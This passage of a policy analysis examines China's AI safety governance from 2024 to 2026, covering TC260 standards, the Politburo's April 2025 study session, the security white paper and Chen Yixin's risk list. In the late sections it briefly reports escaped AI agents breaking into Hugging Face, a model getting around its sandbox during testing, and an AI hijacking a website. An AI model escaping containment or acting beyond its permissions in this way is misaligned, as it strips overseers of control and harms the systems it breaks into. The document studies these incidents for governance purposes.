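The February 2024 document addressed frontier risks in a sentence in its general provisions. TC260 told providers to watch the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks corresponded to this sentence, and the question banks and pass rates did not measure these abilities, so a company could file a service without testing for them.

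SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) already omitted the sentence warning about deception and self-replication. It was published on 17 May 2024, two months before the plenum. The final standard doesn't mention either risk, although the drafters had nine months after the plenum to restore the warning or turn it into a test.

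The final text added detailed assessment methods, checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on a user's own device. It dropped a requirement to assess chip supply. The number of risks, the minimum sizes of the question banks and the pass rates stayed the same as in February 2024.

TC260 may well have moved the subject elsewhere, since self-replication reappeared in Framework 1.0 in September 2024 and loss of control in the standards plan of January 2025. But this moved the warning from a document that companies use to get their services approved to texts that they could ignore.

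### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The plenum had left observers wondering whether China would set up an institute for frontier AI safety. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its organisers presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members:

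- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks linked to MIIT: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development

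The association has no known legal powers. DigiChina saw no clear sign that it was a government office, and its website was only in English. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found no separate staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. The British and American institutes also test models, whereas the Chinese association seemed to exist mainly to represent China in discussions abroad and to advise the government.

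Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who promoted the association in Paris, said it had government support. She said China had chosen a network over a single institute so that everyone working on the subject could take part, according to *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), an account from Tsinghua CISS, the research centre she leads. Singer and colleagues add that this spared the government from choosing among rival institutions.

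Its stated aims exceeded its resources. A six-point document from the launch proposed a global system centred on the United Nations, cooperation against terrorist and criminal uses of AI, and help for developing countries. It also called for scientific agreement on red lines and for governments to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. The English version called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans, while the Chinese version called only for early warning of such systems. The Chinese wording is a weaker commitment because a threshold would have to specify when somebody must act.

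After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, some of China's leading AI experts wanted one too. In June 2024 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a national institute. The plenum's sentence on AI safety came a month later. Singer and colleagues report that some people took it as a sign of support from the top leadership, and several groups appeared to compete to become the national institute in the following months.

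The plenum may thus have helped the association's founders more than it affected anything else in this period. The form they chose matches only part of what the Party had asked for, because the association could serve the Party's aim of taking part in global AI governance from the start but could not supervise anyone.

Three of its members, CAICT, the Beijing academy and the Shanghai laboratory, had already assessed AI systems for safety, in some cases for severe harms such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. CAICT also works closely with the AI Industry Alliance, which in December 2024 persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, to sign voluntary safety commitments. They promised dedicated safety teams, rigorous testing and research on frontier risks. An international set of commitments from May 2024, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI had signed, put more emphasis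 on defining the level of risk at which a developer must act. CAICT had no power to make the 17 companies report on their work, but according to Concordia AI it asked them to explain by 15 March 2025 how their safety teams worked and which datasets they used for testing.

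## The April 2025 Politburo study session on AI

On 25 April 2025, six weeks after regulators released the labelling measure, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since October 2018 and its second overall. Xi told officials there to build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

The 2025 session added oversight to the topic. In 2018 the Politburo had studied the current state and trends of AI development. In 2025 it studied "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, in the translation by CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), translates 监管 as "regulation" rather than "supervision".

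### How the Party prepares a study session

Hu Jintao introduced study sessions in their present form soon after becoming general secretary in 2002. Under Xi, the Politburo has held one about every six weeks, usually on the afternoon of a full Politburo meeting, according to CSET. Party officials choose an expert and work on the lecture with them until it fits the leader's priorities. One professor who lectured in 2013 spent more than three months preparing, ChinaTalk reported, and a lecturer may rehearse three times.

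This helps explain the session's date. ChinaTalk's anonymous author counted back a few months from April to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention with its new models. This is the author's guess, but it fits what is known about the preparation.

The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), listed several purposes of the study sessions beyond expert advice, including sending signals to lower officials, building consensus among the leaders and helping to carry out policy. The readout of the AI session spread quickly. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) included it in its May 2025 study guide as one of twelve items that staff and students had to study. Another was Xi's remarks at a tree-planting event, so inclusion was only a weak sign of importance.

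Some study sessions come shortly before major action. In July 2023, for example, the Politburo studied the governance of military affairs, and a purge removed nine generals that December.

### The lecturer, Zheng Nanning

Zheng Nanning is a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its former president. He works on computer vision and pattern recognition, which enable machines to interpret images and other signals, and more recently on robotics and industrial automation. He also served as a chief scientist in the 863 Program, a long-running state technology programme. The Party did not publish his lecture, so ChinaTalk looked at a talk he gave in 2023 on "embodied intelligence", AI that acts in the physical world through robots and other machines.

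Analysts drew different conclusions from the choice of Zheng. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in the DigiChina forum on the session, considered Zheng a researcher of an older school whose field was not among those then booming. She took the choice as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in recent developments such as large language models. ChinaTalk noted that both experts who had briefed the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its risks, and compared them to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two AI pioneers who warn of catastrophe.

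The comparison is stronger for Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, who had co-written a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that technology had caused disasters before. But from 2016 until at least 2021, he also named giving machines self-awareness and emotions as one of three great challenges for researchers to achieve. That would be an odd goal for someone mainly worried about losing control of AI. His work on robots and factories fits the session's emphasis on practical use at least as well as his remarks on danger fit the paragraph on risk.

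### The readout, paragraph by paragraph

Xinhua opened the readout by summarising Xi's message that China should use the state's power to mobilise resources, be self-reliant, concentrate on applications, and develop AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". A short note on Zheng's lecture followed, and then six paragraphs on Xi's remarks, which total 835 characters in Chinese, counting punctuation.

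| Paragraph | Characters | Share | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening assessment | 206 | 25% | Progress so far, remaining weaknesses, better regulation |
| Research | 125 | 15% | Basic theory, high-end chips, foundational software |
| Industry | 135 | 16% | Applications, data, computing infrastructure |
| Policy support | 138 | 17% | Taxes, procurement, education, talent |
| Risk | 110 | 13% | Faster rule-making and the three systems |
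| International cooperation | 121 | 14% | Help for developing countries, global standards |

The paragraph on risk is the shortest of the six.

In the opening assessment, Xi said China's overall AI strength had leapt but the country was still weak in basic theory and key technologies. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese and English side by side, includes the sentence on these weaknesses. CSET's translation omits it, so it doesn't specify where the "disparities" that China must face are.

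In this paragraph, Xi also told officials to improve the mechanisms for regulating AI. He used the verb 完善, "improve", where the plenum nine months earlier had used 建立, "establish", for the AI safety supervision system. He may have thought that the basic mechanisms now existed, but the change of verb is weak evidence for this because the two phrases describe slightly different things and the plenum's order was still in force.

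The next three paragraphs set out an industrial policy. Xi wanted China to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software, and to build an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) system of hardware and software. DigiChina's editor explains that "independent" means free of troublesome foreign suppliers. Companies were to lead in turning research into products. The state would help through taxes, purchasing, intellectual property rules and access to its facilities, and would teach AI at every level of education.

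Xi then devoted two sentences to risk. In the first, he said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Chinese text uses 前所未有 ("never existed before") for the opportunities and 前所未遇 ("never encountered before") for the risks. The wording stresses that the risks are new, without specifying how severe they are.

In the second sentence, Xi told officials to speed up work on AI laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical criteria. He also told them to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The aim was to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

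Xinhua reported no agency, deadline or budget for the three systems, which could take very different forms. Monitoring might mean testing what new models can do or watching social media for deepfakes. An emergency might be a model that its developer can no longer stop, or a software failure in a hospital. To test new models or respond to one that can't be stopped, the state would have to look inside AI laboratories. To handle deepfakes and software failures, it could mostly extend what the CAC and other agencies already did.

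Xi called AI a potential "international public good". He promised to help countries of the Global South build up their technology and said he hoped for global governance frameworks and standards soon.

### What had changed since 2018

Much of Xi's economic message was the same in 2018 and 2025. In 2018 he had already asked for breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, worried about China's weakness in core technologies, and counted on its abundant data and huge market. His remarks on risk changed more, as a comparison with DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout shows.

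| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | "Potential risks" to analyse and prevent | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Rules | Study legal, ethical and social issues; establish and improve laws and ethics | Speed up laws, policies, application norms and ethical criteria |
| Systems to build | None for risk | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Aim | AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable) | The same phrase |
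| What to protect | The people's interests and national security | Not specified |
| AI techniques mentioned | Deep learning, group intelligence, autonomous operation | None |
| International cooperation | None | A full paragraph |

In 2018, Xi's remarks on risk came at the end of a long passage about using AI in schools, hospitals, elder care and policing. By 2025 that passage was gone and risk had its own paragraph. Xi had also moved from asking for research on legal and ethical issues to asking for faster rules.

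Xinhua's account of the 2025 session does not mention large language models, generative AI or general AI. Readouts are often vague, but the 2018 readout mentioned deep learning, then the leading technique, so vagueness alone does not explain the omission. Neither readout identifies a specific harm, so it is unclear from the 2025 text whether Xi had in mind lost jobs, fraud, cyberattacks or machines beyond human control.

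However, an omission from a readout is weak evidence that Xi didn't say something, as a later session shows. In January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence. In the readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". About four months later the Party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026). In it, Xi repeated the call for the three systems and named the dangers they should address: technology out of control, breaches of ethical norms and misuse of data. Unless editors added this passage afterwards, Xinhua left it out of the readout, so Xi could have been just as specific in April 2025.

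### How specialists read the session

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in the DigiChina forum, expected the most from the session. He wrote that Xi's description of the risks acknowledged AI safety concerns more directly than Xi ever had before, and he thought the concrete instructions pointed to "imminent regulatory action". He also thought the session lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association.

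Singer's case rests partly on the phrase "global public good", which he traced to a 2024 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists at a meeting in Venice on AI safety. ChinaTalk found the borrowing plausible but noted two differences. Xi said "international", which Xinhua's English report mistranslated as "global". More importantly, the scientists called AI *safety* the public good, because reducing the dangers protects every country, whereas Xi was describing AI itself, in a paragraph about spreading the technology to poorer countries. The second difference seriously weakens this part of Singer's argument, since a government can believe that AI benefits the world without worrying much about its dangers.

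Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI drew a more cautious conclusion than Singer from nearly the same evidence. They agreed that China's leaders had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before, and they found a whole paragraph on safety unusual in a document of this rank. But they noted that similar mechanisms already appeared in the 2021 ethics guidelines and the February 2025 revision of the national emergency response plan, and that the standards bodies already had detailed work plans. Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach. They considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed frontier risks.

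Toner was struck by how little the message had changed while the technology had changed so much. She cited the choice of Zheng and the absence of any reference to language models, AI agents or general AI. She argued that the leaders did not want to put these technologies at the centre, at least in public. She did not conclude that they were ignorant of them, since regulators had been writing rules for generative AI.

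Two other contributors to the DigiChina forum paid more attention to the rest of the readout. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the leadership hoped to win its competition with the United States by using AI across the economy, not by racing towards artificial general intelligence. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute concentrated on chips. He read the call for self-reliant hardware and software as a direct response to American export controls and to fear of falling behind, which he thought Chinese leaders probably regarded as an existential threat. Most of the text supports their emphasis, but length is only a rough measure of importance, and a sentence ordering an emergency response system could matter more than a paragraph praising Chinese data.

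ChinaTalk considered the language on risk the most striking part of the readout and more forward-looking than anything Xi had said in 2018. It compared this language to the Association's proposal in Paris for "early warning thresholds", and inferred that the ideas of safety-minded scientists such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had reached the top of the Party. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because the Association's Chinese text had no thresholds, and the plenum had ordered monitoring and early warning for science and technology in general before the Association existed. ChinaTalk also wrote that the plenum's instruction on AI safety "has yet to bear any substantive fruit".

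Loke and Triolo describe the leadership's priorities, while Singer, Wagner and Zhou ask whether its attitude to risk had changed, so the two sets of readings do not necessarily conflict. The main disagreement is between Singer and the two Concordia AI analysts, Wagner and Zhou, over whether the session would lead regulators to do anything they were not already planning. On the evidence available in April 2025, Wagner and Zhou had the better case, because they had checked the new wording against earlier documents and existing plans.

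### Which forecasts later events can check

Singer's forecast of imminent regulation is the easiest to test, as long as the test excludes rules that were already finished when Xi spoke. Those include the labelling measure and the national standard for generative AI, which SAMR issued on the day of the session. The CAC's measure on AI companions, published in draft eight months after the session, is a fairer test. It supports a broad version of the forecast, that more regulation of some kind would follow Xi's words. But Singer wrote of the need to address risks from powerful models, and rules on companion apps depend on how a company uses AI. The narrower version would be confirmed only if regulators created a binding duty triggered by a model's capabilities.

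Wagner and Zhou doubted whether the session would speed up work on standards. Researchers could compare publication dates with the plans of early 2025, but early publication would not show that the session was responsible, because DeepSeek's success was also putting pressure on the standards committees.

Later events have supported Loke's reading. By November 2025 the State Council had issued opinions on "AI Plus", its programme for spreading AI through the economy and society. *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题* (2025) discusses the programme. At the Party's annual economic conference that December, Xi told officials to deepen and expand AI Plus and, in the same line, to improve AI governance, according to Xinhua's summary of the speech.

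State media also mainly emphasised the session's message on development. *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理* (2026), Xinhua's July review of Xi's statements on AI, quoted his lines on chips, basic research and education. It repeated the contrast between unprecedented opportunities and risks, but left out monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The review appeared days before a large AI conference in Shanghai, an occasion that favours good news about the industry.

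That review also supports Toner's prediction that international cooperation would remain a major theme of Chinese AI policy. It gives prominence to help for the Global South and to China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The silence about language models did not last as long. Within three weeks of the session, a Beijing Normal University study bulletin of May 2025 carried a *People's Daily* article on promoting China's large models. Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), a July commentary in *Qiushi* on keeping technology a human tool, opened with large language models. Toner had allowed for this by limiting her claim to what the leaders chose to emphasise.

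Triolo's account of the leadership's fears is harder to check, because export controls and commercial ambition would both lead China to invest in its own chips. The ChinaTalk article proposed judging the Party's seriousness by its actions, and whether anyone builds the three systems is a direct test. In the January 2026 speech, nine months after the AI session, Xi was still telling officials, in exactly the same words, to build them.

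## AI in China's national security doctrine: the May 2025 white paper and after

On 12 May 2025, seventeen days after the Politburo's study session on AI, China published *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office (Erickson, *New White Paper*, 2025). White papers explain policy and place no duty on companies. This one included AI in the holistic national security concept, Xi's doctrine that security covers politics, the economy, technology, society and other areas, and that the state must manage them as a whole. The doctrine influences which dangers from AI officials look for first.

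### The holistic national security concept

Xi introduced the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the Central National Security Commission, which he chairs. The Central Committee had decided at a plenum in November 2013 to create this Party body, to bring all national security work under a single leadership.

The white paper lists 20 fields of national security, starting with politics, the military and territory. AI is nineteenth, between biology and data. The paper says the scope of the list "adjusts dynamically as the country develops", but it describes no procedure for adding a field and doesn't say when AI was added. A place on the list has no legal effect of its own, but it signals to security officials that AI is part of their work. The 2024 plenum had already done this by putting its sentence on AI safety in a chapter on national security.

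China's official national security formula makes the people's safety the aim and political security the foundation. The Diplomat (2025) found that political security, meaning the Party's hold on power and the survival of the socialist system, strongly outranked the other goals in the white paper. Officials must also keep "nonpolitical risks from evolving into political threats". Mass layoffs caused by AI, for example, could become a matter of political security if people blamed the Party for them.

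The white paper also calls on officials to guard against every kind of risk, but above all against systemic ones that could delay or derail "national rejuvenation", and to plan for the worst case. An AI catastrophe would easily qualify as a systemic risk of this kind, though the white paper does not give it as an example.

### AI in the white paper

AI recurs throughout the white paper, but most of the mentions are brief. Trivium China gave AI a larger role in its headline, *New white paper makes AI central to natsec* (2025).

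| Chapter and section | Subject | Passage on AI |
|---|---|---|
| I.1 | The state of the world | AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring "unpredictable risks and challenges" |
| II.1 | Scope of national security | AI is nineteenth of 20 fields |
| III.3 | Economic development | Early planning for AI, alongside a push for high-end chips |
| III.5 | Emerging fields | A "regulatory and assessment system for AI safety and security" |
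| IV.1 | Development and security | Faster legislation on AI, biotechnology and autonomous driving |
| V.2 | International cooperation | An open environment for AI development, and China's work at the United Nations |

Only one sentence, in III.5, is mainly about supervising AI in China. In the official English version, China "has established" the system, but the Chinese verb, 构建 ("build"), has no tense and could describe either finished or continuing work. If the English is accurate, China had completed something very like the plenum's AI safety supervision system within ten months of the plenum. The work was probably still under way. At the study session, Xi was still telling officials to build monitoring and warning systems, and chapter IV of the white paper refers to *promoting* the establishment of a security supervision system for new technologies in general.

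The Chinese name of the system in III.5, 人工智能安全监管和评估体系, repeats word for word the name in the State Council's 2017 AI plan rather than the plenum's newer wording. This is slight evidence that officials saw the plenum's instruction as a continuation of the older task.

### Development as a kind of security

Chapter IV is about balancing development and security, which it compares to the two wings of a bird. It calls high-quality development the country's "primary task" and national security its "top priority", and states that neither is possible without the other.

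The Chinese text stresses development more strongly than the official English translation. Where the English has "stagnation leads to insecurity", the Chinese has 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". China's science minister had made much the same argument in 2024. For AI, it means that an official who wants to delay a powerful model has to count the delay as a risk to national security. The chapter gives no rule for cases where development and security conflict, so a minister who wants stricter testing and one who wants faster releases can both cite it.

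### The threats that the doctrine joins

The white paper gives far more space to political and ideological security than to AI. Its section on protecting the Party's rule is more than ten times as long as its sentence on supervising AI. The section covers hostile propaganda, "color revolutions" and control of the online environment. The CAC already had all three in mind when it regulated chatbots.

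The white paper also discusses dependence on foreign technology in several passages. It calls for breakthroughs in high-end chips and industrial software, condemns export controls and "technology wars", and describes China's right to development as a red line. The Chinese text acknowledges that other countries still control some key technologies, but the English version omits this clause.

On data leaks, the white paper cites six mechanisms under the Data Security Law, including monitoring and early warning, emergency response, and security reviews. On cyberattacks, it promises to protect critical infrastructure and describes China as a victim. Its discussion of military forces for new domains does not mention AI.

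The white paper's passages on AI do not mention loss of control, although TC260 had described that danger in its first safety framework eight months earlier. The closest reference is to the "unpredictable" risks of AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

### Chen Yixin and the Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security runs China's intelligence services and secret police and reports to the Party's top political-legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Its visible role in AI policy has been to issue warnings, many under the name of its minister, Chen Yixin.

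In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an essay marking the tenth anniversary of the holistic concept, Chen counted Hong Kong's national security law and a growing body of security legislation among the concept's achievements and called for more technological self-reliance. On 15 April 2026, twelve years to the day after Xi introduced the concept, the Party journal *Qiushi* published another article by Chen. In it, he described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

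Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published his fullest discussion of AI in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives the article's full title, which calls for a strong "security barrier" around AI. The same phrase appears in the white paper's heading on emerging fields. Chen opened with Xi's words from the April 2025 study session on promoting AI and improving its regulation, then summarised Xi's thinking under eight headings. In Cowhig's translation in *2026* (2026), the first heading describes AI as a strategic industry, and the second describes innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline.

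Chen went on to list six risks. The Chinese text in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) has them in this order:

| | Risk | Chen's examples | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Models that find software flaws and link them into attacks | American models, and some states and organisations |
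| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Data mining; secrets typed into foreign AI products | Foreign spies, careless users, insecure software agents |
| 4 | Technology monopoly | Export controls, blacklists of companies, closed models | Countries with a lead in AI |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability | The technology itself, and laws that lag behind it |
| 6 | Warfare | AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Military competition |

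Chen follows the doctrine in putting political security first, so the order may not reflect Chen's own view of what is most urgent. The passages on the first five risks differ little in length, but the longest is on cyberattack, at about 210 Chinese characters, compared with about 190 on espionage, 180 on political security, 170 on social governance and 150 on technology monopoly.

On political security, Chen stressed the scale of AI use. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the units of text that language models process. He wrote that enemies could now produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Much of this is an existing problem with online content that AI has made larger.

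Chen was more specific about cyberattacks. He cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking had entered a new stage, in which attackers could find flaws on an industrial scale, automate whole operations and set AI against AI. He thought this posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but, as Martin pointed out, did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

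China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and more research on chips and software. He also called for an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and for faster work on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight.

The platform resembles the monitoring and early warning systems, two of the three Xi had ordered in April 2025. In China Daily's account, Chen did not specify who would run it or whether companies would have to report to it. His request for laws on research and development could be more important, because the generative AI measures exempt research and internal use. A law could remove that exemption, but it might equally just fund and encourage research.

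### Wide oversight, with the danger mostly abroad

A doctrine that joins so many threats gives officials a reason to regulate nearly every use of AI. They can treat a chatbot as an ideological risk, a foreign coding assistant as a data-leak risk, and a hospital system as a public safety risk. They can therefore widen oversight without first agreeing on which AI danger matters most. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also requires cybersecurity work to follow the holistic national security concept, as Zhang Linghan explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*.

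The same breadth allows the doctrine to cover severe risks. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025) started from "bottom-line thinking", the doctrine's term for planning around the worst case. He argued that researchers had treated AI too much like an ordinary social risk and should prepare for an AI "Chernobyl", with safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. The paper shows that someone could argue for frontier-focused oversight entirely in the Party's own vocabulary. It doesn't establish what the leadership thinks, because Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials.

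By December 2026 similar ideas had appeared in *People's Daily*. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, Zhang Hongshi (2026), the head of a provincial academy of social sciences, listed loss of control alongside malicious misuse as a risk. He called for special monitoring of high-risk systems, audit records and a human able to intervene. He was building on Xi's July speech about keeping AI under human control. But Zhang's stricter rules are for high-risk *applications*, so they might not cover a laboratory with a dangerous model but no customers.

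Chen's article shows the main weakness of framing AI as a national security problem. Most of his six risks involve foreign states, spies or hostile groups, and none is AI escaping human control. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Chen named only American models, but if the danger lies in what a model can do, a Chinese model with the same abilities as Mythos deserves the same scrutiny.

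Framing AI security around foreign threats also favours measures such as restricting foreign products, protecting data and funding domestic chips, none of which requires Chinese developers to test their models. Some of these measures may even increase the danger from Chinese models if they speed up development without increasing testing.

The doctrine is also in some tension with China's diplomacy. In July 2026 Xi asked countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI, according to Xinhua. The white paper likewise rejects "over-securitization", in the same section that lists 20 fields of national security. Chinese officials would reply that China's concept protects its own development, while American export controls block the development of others. Even so, such a wide definition of security makes it difficult to say where over-securitization begins.

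### Security agencies as a route to the leadership

One argument for taking the security frame more seriously is that security officials could bring frontier risk to the top of the Party sooner than the ministries that promote AI. Party leaders have long-established channels for hearing about threats to the state, including the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs. A warning that a model can attack power stations fits those channels better than a paper on machine alignment does.

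Scientists worried about severe AI risks have also described them as security threats. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They called this an unprecedented risk to critical infrastructure and national security, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). A month earlier, Tsinghua CISS had published a collection of papers on terrorists and criminals misusing frontier AI, following talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and a Swiss-based mediation group. Chen's passage on Mythos describes the same fall in the skill and cost needed for an attack, though there is no sign that he drew on either text.

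That passage comes closer to frontier-focused oversight than anything in the white paper. Chen named specific models, described their capabilities and linked those capabilities to severe harm. Four days later his ministry released details of an incident in which AI "hijacked" a website and secretly set up an "underground forum" (中新网, *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节*, 2026). If the AI acted without human direction, the ministry was publicising a form of loss of control that Chen had left off his list.

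The argument is plausible for cyberattacks and weapons, where an intelligence service has an enemy to find. It is weaker for a Chinese model that accidentally escapes its developer's control, because spotting that danger depends more on testing inside Chinese laboratories than on watching foreign ones.

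## August to December 2025: the second safety framework and the amended Cybersecurity Law

Between August and October 2025, the State Council, TC260 and the national legislature each issued a text that dealt with AI safety. The State Council's plan for spreading AI through the economy repeated Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260's second framework went further than its first in describing how AI could escape human control or help terrorists obtain weapons, but like the first, it was not binding. The legislature then added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, so the Party's wording on AI safety can be compared with a statute.

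### Adoption targets and safety in the AI Plus opinions

The State Council completed its opinions on AI Plus on 21 August and published them five days later. It addressed them to provincial governments and ministries and placed no duty on companies. The English text in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) gives two numerical targets for the use of AI agents and new kinds of smart device, which should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The opinions do not explain how to measure use.

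The document deals with safety mainly in item 14, the last numbered item, which is two sentences long and takes up less than a twentieth of the text. In the first sentence, the State Council asks for protection against models whose workings nobody can explain, false answers and biased algorithms, which are faults of ordinary products. In the second, it tells officials to "establish and improve AI technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response systems", almost exactly as Xi had put it in April. In four months, the instruction had moved from the readout of a Party meeting into a government document that every ministry had to implement.

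The State Council did not say which ministry should build the three systems, or by when. It put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI Plus as a whole. The economic planners had favoured faster development in the 2024 debates.

Two other items are relevant to oversight. The State Council called in item 13 for legislation on the "healthy development" of AI and told officials to "optimize" security assessment and filing, which could mean making them stricter or easier. It asked in item 7 for better ways to assess what models can do. The stated purpose is to help developers improve their models, but a regulator looking for dangerous abilities would need such assessments too.

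Length is a rough measure of priority, as it was for the April readout. The difference in precision is more informative, because it is much easier to tell whether a local official has reached 70 percent than whether they have done enough to "strengthen" a mechanism. In December, Chongqing's municipal government (2025) set targets in *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* of passing 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and 80 percent by 2027.

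### What changed in Framework 2.0

TC260's second framework came out on 15 September 2025, during the annual Cybersecurity Week. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) reports that China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, developed it with research institutes and companies. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in a state science newspaper, attributes the drafting to "the Chinese government", which makes the framework sound more authoritative than it is. In its own announcement, the CAC calls it a technical document of the standards committee; the English text is in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

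The main differences from the first version are these:

| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent in the technology; arising from use | The same two, plus wider effects on society and the environment |
| Loss of control | Last of the ethical risks | Part of a new governance principle, and first in an appendix on trustworthy AI |
| Grading | Grading of AI systems, as a concept only | Five levels of risk, judged by three factors |
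| Open-source models | No developed account of their risks | Inherited defects and criminal misuse |
| Guidelines arranged by | Who is acting, such as a developer or user | Stage, from research to everyday use |

The third class of risk includes energy use and unemployment. TC260 had mentioned employment only vaguely in 2024, but it now expected a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also worried that people who relied on AI would lose the ability to study and create independently. These additions broaden oversight to include the effects of millions of people using ordinary products.

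TC260 also listed emotional dependence on AI that imitates human company. Three months later the CAC published its draft measure on AI companions, a product the State Council had encouraged in its AI Plus opinions that August. A risk from everyday use could therefore move quickly from TC260's catalogue to a draft of binding rules, although the timing does not prove that the framework prompted the measure.

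### Loss of control and weapons

The new principle combines trustworthy application with preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, explained it in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily (2025), Wang thought the main aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control, and called this a "major leap". Wang also said the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, among other things.

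The first framework had already included loss of control in a list of risks, and the second made it a principle for the whole document. The committee also made the scenario more specific by allowing for a sudden leap in a model's capability. If that happened, a developer might have little time to react, and a safety test from a few months earlier would offer little reassurance.

The framework's countermeasures are more specific than its principles. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), TC260 wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages of an AI system and proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such controls can help if the operator notices the problem in time and the model is still running on machines the operator controls. TC260 did not require tests of whether a model could bypass them.

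TC260 warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sheehan and Singer thought this was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. TC260 said extremists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers a question.

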